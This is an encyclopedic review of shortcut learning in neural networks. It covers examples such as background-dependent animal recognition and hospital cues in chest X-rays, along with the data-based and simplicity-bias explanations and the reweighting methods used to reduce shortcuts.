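# Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks and the Discrimination of Fine Differences

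## What a shortcut is, and what fine discrimination is

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the program's answers match the ones people have supplied. Training often results in shortcut learning, in which the network gets the answers right by relying on a property that merely accompanies the right answer in the examples, and goes wrong where that property is absent or misleading. Researchers have found shortcut learning in networks that sort photographs, read medical scans and judge arguments. They have also found networks that give the same answer to two inputs that look or read almost alike, even though a small detail makes the right answers different. Researchers disagree about whether these two faults have the same cause.

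Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a very simple example of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke it. It had learned to classify the pictures by the object's position rather than its shape.

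A person would sort the training pictures by shape, but sorting by position works just as well, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The data did not show which of these rules the network's designers intended. The network's design also mattered. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in the image, so it could not have learned the position shortcut.

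### The taxonomy of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues treat any trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to answers, and arrange the possible rules in nested sets. The widest set holds every rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. The next set holds the rules that fit the training data. Some of these fit because the network memorised the training pictures, and they fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is called overfitting. A narrower set holds the rules that also pass a test on new data from the same source (called "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). Rules based on shape, position or pixel count all belong to this set. The innermost set holds the intended rule, which keeps working when objects move or change size. A shortcut passes the test on similar data but fails when conditions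 change, because it relies on something other than what the task-setters intended.

Developers usually split one pool of data at random into a training set and a test set, so the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, however large the test set is. Distinguishing them requires a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. The taxonomy also depends on human judgement. The paper concedes that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

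Some later work tries to define shortcuts without relying on anyone's view of the task's purpose. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part carries, but in deployment it carries none. This definition is precise, but it excludes the stars and moons example. Shape fully determines the answer in those training pictures, so position adds no information and does not count as spurious. Gaps like this support the claim in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. The nested sets cover more cases, but using them requires someone to say what the task was for.

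### Cows on grass and pneumonia by hospital

The best-known example outside the laboratory is a network that recognises a cow on grass but not on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues took it from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which uses output from a commercial tagging service as an illustration. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five tags included water and beach but no animal. For another seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

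Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same paper also includes measurements on pictures from wildlife cameras. Each camera stands in one spot, so its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from those locations and nine new ones. It misclassified 19 percent of the animal pictures from familiar places and 41 percent of those from new places, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8 and 20 percent. The error rate still more than doubled in new places, so the scenery around the animal is probably only part of the explanation. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place.

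In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 percent of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from the third system, Indiana University's. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

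A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test, where the network scored 0.931. That rule can't rank patients within a single hospital, and the network's score also dropped when it was tested on one hospital at a time, to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its pooled score therefore seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

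According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network recognized the hospital by a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Zech and colleagues saw a strong response to the token, but in a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. That network identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It did not need the token, since most regions of an image were enough on their own, so painting over the token would not have removed the shortcut.

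Their best evidence that networks exploit which hospital an X-ray came from is an experiment with artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the hospitals varied. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on internal data and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases were at Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the direction of the change is hard to explain in any other way. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) later reported the same pattern for COVID-19, with high accuracy on X-rays from sources the models had seen and poor accuracy on others.

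### Cues, predictivity and availability

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to make a decision, such as grass, position, or the look of one hospital's scans. The intended cue is the one that the people who set the task want the model to use. A spurious correlation occurs when an unintended cue correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

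Cues differ in predictivity and availability, two properties that the older literature tended to conflate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label in the training data. If the labels are +1 and −1, and the sign of a cue z points to one of them, the cue's predictivity is the probability that the sign of z equals the label. A cue with a predictivity of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, whatever its predictivity. In their artificial data, Hermann and colleagues make a cue more available by amplifying it, for instance by giving it more pixels, and less available by passing it through layers of random nonlinear transformation, so that the network has more to undo.

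Using an unintended cue is not always an error. When two cues are correlated, the statistically best classifier for the training data may rely on both; a cow, for example, is more likely to be on grass than on sand. Hermann and colleagues therefore first compute how much an optimal classifier would rely on the more available cue, and count only the excess as shortcut bias. A cue's availability and its correlation with the label are also harder to separate in trained networks than in theory. In experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the cue's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label.

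### Minimal pairs and resemblance

Fine discrimination means giving different answers to inputs that are alike overall but differ in a detail that matters. *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts general recognition, such as telling a cat from a dog, with the harder task of deciding whether two photographs show the very same object.

The cleanest way to study fine discrimination is with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in only one respect, where that difference changes the right answer. (Some authors use the term more loosely; *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) requires only that the inputs differ in exactly one controlled dimension.) *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives a good example from a task about the order of events. One sentence says that a colonel's career followed a normal progression once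 NASA had picked her as an astronaut. The other changes only "once" to "before", which reverses the order of the two events.

A resemblance-matching model answers by overall similarity to known cases, without checking the detail that determines the correct answer, so it will treat these sentences as the same. The star-and-moon network arguably did something different, because it based its answer on a single cue, whereas a resemblance-matcher uses much of the input but gives the decisive part too little weight. Both can produce the same wrong answer on a minimal pair, which is one reason they are easy to confuse.

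### What happens inside the network

Some of the later explanations depend on where in the network the detail gets lost. The encoder is the part of a model that turns the input into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the input. The readout is the part that turns the representation into an answer. No readout can separate two inputs that have the same representation, and it may not use the difference even when the representations differ. This division is visible in the design of vision-language models, which take images and text together. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the typical design as a vision encoder, a language model and a small network connecting them.

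Training adjusts encoder and readout so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the answers are. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For N training examples with inputs x and right answers y, and with θ standing for all the adjustable values, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. An example adds about 0.69 to the sum when that probability is one half, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The formula contains no term for how the network arrived at the probability. A rule by position and a rule by shape that are equally confident and equally correct on the training pictures have exactly the same loss. Geirhos and colleagues go a step further and remark that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

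### How researchers test for these faults

Three designs supply most of the evidence, and each has blind spots that matter for what follows.

The simplest way to check for a shortcut is to test the model under a distribution shift, as with the new camera locations and the Indiana X-rays. A controlled version divides the test data into groups, one for each combination of label and unintended cue, and reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for this purpose called Waterbirds. They combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. They also grouped CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, in the same way. The accuracies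 below are for networks with standard training.

| Dataset | Question | Unintended cue | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair? | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from the other, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 (follows, with a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

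The gap between the last two columns shows that a good average can hide a group on which the network mostly fails. It is weaker evidence about why the network fails, because the groups in which the cue misleads are also the rare ones. A network may do badly on waterbirds over land partly because it has seen only 56 of them. The networks fitted these rare examples almost perfectly in training, so the failure is in generalizing to new cases. Somebody also has to name the cue in advance, so a shortcut that nobody has thought of goes unmeasured. A good score also guarantees little beyond the groups as defined. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method with a high worst-group accuracy lost about 34.7 percent when the make-up of the minority group changed.

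Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and that most current models do poorly on. The last condition makes sense for finding faults, but it selects for failure, so tests chosen this way are weak evidence of how often networks fail in general.

A cue conflict test uses images in which two cues point to different categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) used style transfer to give a cat's outline the texture of elephant skin, and a standard image network classed the result as an Indian elephant with 63.9 percent confidence. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the full test has 1,280 such images in 16 categories. A network's shape bias is n<sub>s</sub> / (n<sub>s</sub> + n<sub>t</sub>), where n<sub>s</sub> is the number of times it names the outline's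 category and n<sub>t</sub> is the number of times it names the texture's category.

This measures which cue the network follows when both are present. It cannot show that the network is unable to use the other cue, and the "right" answer is a convention, since no real cat has an elephant's skin. The ratio also leaves out every image on which the network named neither category, so a network that recognises 50 outlines and 50 surfaces gets the same score as one that recognises 600 of each. The test may also favour the surface cue from the start. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the surface cue in these images keeps some colour and local shape and covers more of the picture than the outline does. How much this undermines the original finding about texture is left to the discussion of the sceptical view.

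Minimal pairs avoid the problem of impossible objects, because both members can be ordinary. Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small edits to test items from ten existing language datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. (In an adversarial example, by contrast, the edit changes the model's answer but not the right answer.) The edits keep most of the surface patterns of the original wording, so a model that relies on those patterns cannot tell the versions apart. Models' accuracy fell on the edited items, by up to 25 percent in some cases. Gardner and colleagues also scored consistency, a stricter measure that gives credit only when the model is right on every version. On pairs with two possible answers, a model that always gives both members the same answer gets half the items right and none of the pairs.

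Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that such tests have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's decision boundary is wrong near that example, but a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody tried. A failure also doesn't show whether the encoder lost the detail or the readout ignored it, and the answer format can contribute to the failure. *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of images that differ in one object, attribute, count or position. GPT 5.4 scored 19.6 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.9, but to earn credit a model had to describe the change, name the changed thing and draw accurate boxes around the place. GPT 5.4's boxes overlapped the true regions by only 24 percent on average, so its low score may reflect difficulty drawing boxes more than difficulty seeing differences. A far smaller model that Mu and colleagues trained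 on about 8,000 similar pairs scored 72.8 even without their special method.

Researchers disagree about what causes these failures, and some doubt that they are as serious as they look. One view blames the training data. If nearly every cow in the images stands on grass, a network learns to use grass because it helps predict the label. Another view blames the learning process, in which networks learn the easier cue first even when a better one is available (simplicity bias). A third blames the training objective, which does little to push a network towards a finer cue once a coarse one has made the loss small. Other researchers report that the finer cue is often present in the representation, and they blame the readout for not using it. Sceptics reply that flawed tests and unfair comparisons have made networks seem to rely on shortcuts more than they do.

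## The view that the training data reward shortcuts

According to the first view, a network that takes a shortcut has learned its training data well. Training lowers the average error on the examples supplied, and any cue that correlates with the label helps lower that error, even if the cue has nothing to do with what the label means. The network's rule therefore reflects the data, and the remedy is to collect different data or change how much each example counts.

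D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term "structural failure" for the cases that fit this account best, in which no rule that ignores the unintended cue can reach the lowest error on data like the training data. One of their examples is a network that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around the lesions they judged cancerous, and may have based that judgement on things the photographs did not show. The best possible rule for such photographs has to use the ink. But a network used in diagnosis will be given photographs of lesions that no doctor has marked yet.

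### What a 95 percent cue is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much a shortcut can contribute. Suppose that two kinds of animal are equally common in a set of photographs, and that the background agrees with the label in 95 percent of them. A network that knows nothing should give each answer a probability of one half, and its cross-entropy loss is then ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Now take a rule that looks only at the background and is calibrated, meaning that its confidence equals the rate at which it is right. It gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal that the background suggests, and its average loss is

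$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199$$

The background alone has removed 71 percent of the loss, so learning the intended cue can reduce the loss by at most the remaining 0.199 nats. Likewise, if a network had already learned a perfect rule based on shape, using the background could not reduce the loss further.

If the correlation reverses, so that only 5 percent of the images still agree, the same rule is right 5 percent of the time. Its loss rises to about 2.85 nats, four times that of a network that guesses, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong label on the other 95 percent.

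When the intended cue is imperfect, even an ideal learner will keep using the background. Suppose the animal's shape, as far as the network can detect it, indicates the right answer 90 percent of the time, and the two cues err independently. The best rule then weights each cue's vote by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the cue's predictivity, and adds the votes. Shape gets a weight of 2.20 and the background gets 2.94, so the rule follows the background whenever they disagree. The best rule for the training data therefore gives the wrong answer on every image with a misleading background. Adding shape to the background lowers the loss from 0.199 to 0.119 nats but leaves accuracy at 95 percent.

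In the preprint *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, learns these log-odds weights if it has unlimited data and the cues are independent given the label. Alavi also trained a deep network on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues added (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which agreed with the label 95 percent of the time. The animals alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73 percent. The network reached 99.2 percent on new pictures with the same correlations, but 0.0 percent in its worst group. When Alavi randomised all four cues in the training pictures, worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9 percent, close to the limit for the animals alone.

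### Datasets that classifiers can recognise

The calculation assumes a biased dataset, and Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked how biased commonly used datasets were. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used for object and scene recognition, and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection an image came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. The task might have been easy because some collections contained more city streets and others more landscapes, so they repeated it with only cropped images of cars from five collections. The classifier still scored 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and another had disproportionately many racing cars.

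They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested each classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain a car above those that don't. It averaged 53.4 percent when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 percent when they came from different ones. Both averages give each test collection equal weight, so the drop can't be due to some collections being harder than others. Part of it may have causes other than shortcuts, however, because labelers for different collections don't always mean the same thing by a category.

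These classifiers used hand-designed features and much simpler learning methods than deep networks do, but they still failed to generalize. This supports the data view because it suggests that the problem predates deep learning and does not depend on it.

Torralba and Efros also studied what datasets leave out. A dataset defines "car" partly through pictures of things that are not cars, but it can include only a tiny sample of those things. When they tested detectors on non-examples pooled from all six datasets, performance fell by about 20 percent for three of the datasets, apparently because some of the unfamiliar non-examples looked too much like the target. The same reasoning applies to fine discrimination. If hardly anything in the training data looks like a car without being one, a network can rely on general resemblance with very little increase in its loss. If one training example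 in a thousand requires a small detail to choose between two answers, a network that guesses on those examples adds only 0.0007 nats to its average loss.

### Watermarks and tumours

Biases like these can survive in very large collections. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found one in ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories on which researchers have trained a large share of image networks. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle that names a carton factory or a contact there. No carton pictures in the validation set have this watermark. ResNet-50, a standard image network, recognised 48 percent of the validation cartons, compared with 76 percent of validation images overall.

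Li and colleagues laid a transparent watermark over every validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. The rise on cartons is the better evidence of a shortcut. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points across all the images, so much of the overall fall probably has another cause, such as the watermark obscuring the object.

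Training on far more data weakened the effect without removing it. CLIP networks, which are trained to match images with captions, learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points when the watermark was present. A larger sample of the web still contains the web's correlations, and Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train such models.

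In medicine, the accompanying cue may be a real property of the disease. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning* (2026) announced a study of networks that predict a tumour's molecular traits from microscope images. Muhammad Dawood led the study, which was published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”* (2026). Mutations in the BRAF gene, for example, often occur with microsatellite instability, another tumour feature. A network can predict the mutation from signs of the instability, which makes it unreliable for patients who have only one of the two.

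The researchers checked for this by testing the networks within subgroups, such as patients whose tumours all had microsatellite instability or whose breast cancers were all high-grade. Accuracy fell substantially. For some predictions, the networks also scored only slightly higher than tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record (just over 80 percent compared with around 75 percent).

Accuracy within subgroups would fall for any rule that used the second feature, including the best possible one. The result therefore shows that the networks depended on accompanying features, but not that a better cue was available. If a mutation leaves little visible trace in the tissue, the image may contain no intended cue. That would be a pure case of D'Amour and colleagues' structural failure, and neither a new network nor a new training method would fix it.

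The natural response is to audit the data before relying on a model. G-AUDIT, for example, searches datasets for likely shortcuts. Any such search depends on which properties of the examples people have recorded or can measure. ImageNet has no labels for watermarks, so Li and colleagues had to discover the watermark shortcut themselves.

### Changing how much each example counts

If the mix of examples produces the shortcut, changing the mix should remove it. The Waterbirds dataset allows a direct test because the background matches the kind of bird in 95 percent of the training images. The simplest change is to draw equally often from each of the four groups (waterbirds and landbirds, each over water and over land). The background then matches the kind of bird only half the time, so it no longer predicts the label.

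Sagawa and colleagues compared this equal sampling with a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Standard training minimises the average loss, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here L<sub>g</sub> is the average loss on group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so a group that is hard to learn influences training more than it would by its size alone.

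Both methods need someone to record the group of every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to do without those records. They trained a standard network for a limited time and collected the training examples it got wrong. Then they trained a second network, counting each of those examples many times. A briefly trained network tends to fit the examples that follow the shortcut and miss the exceptions, so its errors serve as a rough list of the exceptions.

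The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the last two from Liu and colleagues, whose standard networks did somewhat better on the worst groups in two of the three datasets.

| Training method | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group | MultiNLI: average | MultiNLI: worst group |
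|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (2019 comparison) | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| Standard (2021 comparison) | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 72.6 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 24 and 36 points and lowered average accuracy by about two. Both changes fit the data view. Average accuracy is measured on data with the same correlation as the training set, so a network that stops using a usually correct cue should lose a little. The result on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, fits less well, because equal sampling slightly lowered worst-group accuracy there. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the sampling emphasized the rarest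 group too much, to the detriment of the others.

Just Train Twice gives the view more detailed support. On the Waterbirds dataset, the group with the lowest accuracy under standard training was waterbirds on land. The first network misclassified 87.5 percent of them, so they made up 19.1 percent of its errors but only 1.2 percent of the training images. Liu and colleagues then replaced each image on the error list with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 86 percent. When they instead removed all the waterbirds on water from the list, it fell to 80.7 percent. The number of examples the second network saw from each group mattered much more than which images they were.

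The method still requires some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small set of labelled validation images to decide how long to train the first network and how heavily to weight its errors. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7 to 62.5 percent. As few as 119 labelled images were enough to prevent this drop, but someone still had to know to label the background.

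That knowledge is often missing in practice. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared many such methods without giving them any information about subgroups. On records of patients with acute heart disease, Just Train Twice did substantially worse than standard training in the worst group. They also prove that any division of a population into groups includes at least one group for which, if group DRO leaves it out, either standard training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than standard training would. They do not claim that every omission does harm.

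### Removing one shortcut among several

Most of these experiments deal with one unintended cue at a time, but real images contain many. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that removing the known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study images with multiple shortcuts. Each picture shows a car against a background, beside another object such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and the task is to tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks. The background and the object each match the kind of car in 95 percent of the training pictures. The two cues are independent given the kind of car, so both match in 90.25 percent of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25 percent.

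Li and colleagues report that methods for reducing one shortcut tend to increase reliance on another, which they compare to Whac-A-Mole. Alavi later saw this pattern with Just Train Twice on UrbanCars. The method removed the loss of accuracy on pictures where only the background was unusual, but increased the loss to 16.4 points on pictures where only the object was unusual. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 20.0 to 71.2 percent.

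The same trade-off may occur on ImageNet, depending on the measure. Li and colleagues tested a standard network and one trained on pictures with altered textures, which discourages it from using texture. When they added the watermark, accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for the texture-trained network and 40 for the standard one, so by that measure the texture-trained network relied on the watermark more. But its overall accuracy fell by less, 17.3 points compared with 26.7.

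Alavi's model shows that this pattern can arise even if the network's reliance on the remaining shortcut never changes. In the earlier example, the shape and background had weights of 2.20 and 2.94. Suppose the images also have a watermark that is right 93 percent of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.59. If only the watermark is misleading in an image, the total for the right answer is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55, so the classifier gets it right. Randomising the background in training reduces its weight to zero. The total is then 2.20 − 2.59 = −0.39, so the classifier gets the same image wrong. The watermark's weight is unchanged, but the background no longer helps to offset it.

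So a drop in accuracy on one group does not by itself show that a network has come to rely more on the other cue. In Alavi's model, removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on particular groups in this way, but never worst-group accuracy. It also isn't necessary to remove every shortcut, as long as the intended cue outweighs all those that remain.

Experiments with photographs are consistent with this. Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two unintended cues, a background that matched the correct label 95 percent of the time and a watermark that matched it 90 percent of the time. The table shows the results when the training images had random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

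| Randomised in training | Accuracy where only the watermark misleads | Accuracy where only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3 | 91.9 | 66.5 |
| Background | 93.5 | not given here | 93.4 |
| Watermark | not given here | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| Both | not given here | not given here | 98.2 |

The rise from 66.5 to 98.2 percent is some of the best evidence for the data view, because the network's design stayed the same. However, Alavi's method also adds a penalty when the network's outputs for an image and its edited copy differ, so the change in data may not account for the whole rise.

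The benefit depends on the quality of the edits. In a training set where only the backgrounds were randomised, Alavi pasted a bird of the wrong kind into 5 percent of the images without changing the labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. The bird now predicted the label slightly less reliably, and the network could still use the watermark instead.

### What the data leave undecided

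The calculation with imperfect cues fits the ink marks and the tumours better than the birds. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many perception tasks the relevant features are enough to recover the label with high certainty. In that case a rule that ignores the background can be as accurate as any other, so the training data allow the shortcut but don't require it.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. If the shortcut were simply the solution that best fits the data, two networks trained in the same way should have the same defects. They tested this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records by varying choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, which fixes the network's starting values and the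 order of the examples. The networks did about equally well on familiar data but behaved differently on tests designed to expose their weaknesses.

The remedy depends on whether the failure is structural or the problem is underspecified. Removing the shortcut behind a structural failure must lower accuracy on familiar data. In an underspecified problem, a good rule can replace the shortcut without losing accuracy on familiar data, but finding that rule requires some criterion other than performance on those data.

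Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds show that training on the same images can produce very different accuracy in the worst group. With standard settings, their network scored 60.0 percent in that group. Adding a strong penalty on large weights lowered the score to 21.3 percent, and stopping training early lowered it to 6.7 percent. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8 and 97.3 percent.

A defender of the data view could reply that the restrained networks reflect the data most accurately, because they follow the common pattern and do not fit the exceptions. But how closely a network follows the pattern would then depend on the limits placed on it as well as on the data. Those limits also affect reweighting. With standard settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1 percent, the same as standard training, because the network had fitted every training example almost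 perfectly and no group had much loss left to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7 percent.

The data view has the most trouble explaining ties, as with the stars and moons, where position and shape predicted the label equally well. Adding pictures that break the tie would help, but it would not explain why the network relied on position without them. The log-odds weights don't explain this either, because they are infinite for any cue that is always right. In Alavi's model, by contrast, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, gradually gives each cue influence in proportion to the square of its size in the input, so a cue twice as large counts four times as much.

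Networks may also favor one cue more than the log-odds predict when the cues are not equally predictive. In Alavi's bird photographs, the log-odds would give the background 1.3 times the influence of the watermark, but the background's measured influence on the standard network was 1.7 times the watermark's.

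## The view that networks learn the easier cue first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on rules that are easy to compute. It would explain cases such as the stars and moons, where two cues predict the label equally well. On this account, a network trained by gradient descent learns the easier cue first, and once it relies on that cue, it learns the other slowly or not at all. A stronger claim is that simplicity bias can make a network use the easier cue even when the other predicts the label better.

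### Digits joined to vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images that joined an easy cue, a handwritten digit, to a hard one, a small colour photograph. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy.

To find out which half the networks were using, Shah and colleagues randomised one half at a time. When they swapped the digits between images and left the photographs in place, the networks did no better than guessing. When they swapped the photographs instead, neither accuracy nor the spread of the networks' confidence scores changed. The networks' answers did not depend on the photographs, although a network trained on the photographs alone told cars from trucks 95.4 percent of the time.

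This result is consistent with the data view, because the digit alone is enough to give the right answer and the photograph adds no information. Another of their experiments, in which the inputs were lists of numbers, is harder to reconcile with that view. One number was a simple but noisy cue, and a single cut-off on it gave the right answer 95 percent of the time. Each of the other numbers was a complex but perfectly reliable cue. Its values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two classes, so separating the classes took six cut-offs.

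Networks trained without the simple cue learned the bands and reached 100 percent accuracy. With the simple cue present, they reached only 94 to 95 percent on new data, and randomising that cue reduced their accuracy to chance. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings, but none prevented this. The bands were always right, so under the log-odds rule from the previous section, the best classifier would give them unlimited weight and ignore the noisy simple cue. The networks relied on the simple cue instead, which is strong evidence that networks can learn a shortcut even when it is not the best way to classify the training data.

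These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result holds more widely. They measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces that a boundary needs to make the best use of it, a number nobody can count for natural cues such as grass or fur. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to a much broader class of datasets. In these datasets, the cues are independent given the label, exactly one cue separates the classes with a single cut-off, and at least one other separates them in a more complicated way. They prove that if training converges, an extremely wide network with one hidden layer relies only on the single-cut-off cue, however many complex cues there are.

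Their proof also suggests why the network uses the simple boundary. Training of this kind converges to the network that, for a fixed total size of weights, has the highest confidence on its least certain example. A simple boundary gives more confidence than a banded one for the same total size of weights, so any weight used for the bands would be wasted. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, but Morwani and colleagues report that networks trained on Waterbirds and on a set of ordinary photographs also used only a small part of the information in their inputs.

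### What makes a cue available

A cue can also be easy to use because it is large. Hermann and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the intended cue always had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut was larger, in some runs 64 times as large. Networks relied more on the shortcut when the two cues were equally predictive and, if the difference in size was great enough, even when the shortcut was less predictive.

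The design of the network mattered too. On the same data, deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias. So did networks with nonlinear units such as ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Linear models had little bias. A linear model can cancel a difference in size by giving the larger cue a smaller weight, and when both cues are imperfect, its loss has a single lowest point at which it has done so. (When both cues are perfect there is no lowest point, because larger weights always reduce the loss a little further. That is why size still mattered for ties in Alavi's model.)

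Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. An image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the label. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues on networks already trained on photographs. The test images combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, and the texture also filled the background. As the researchers faded the background texture, the networks classified more images by shape.

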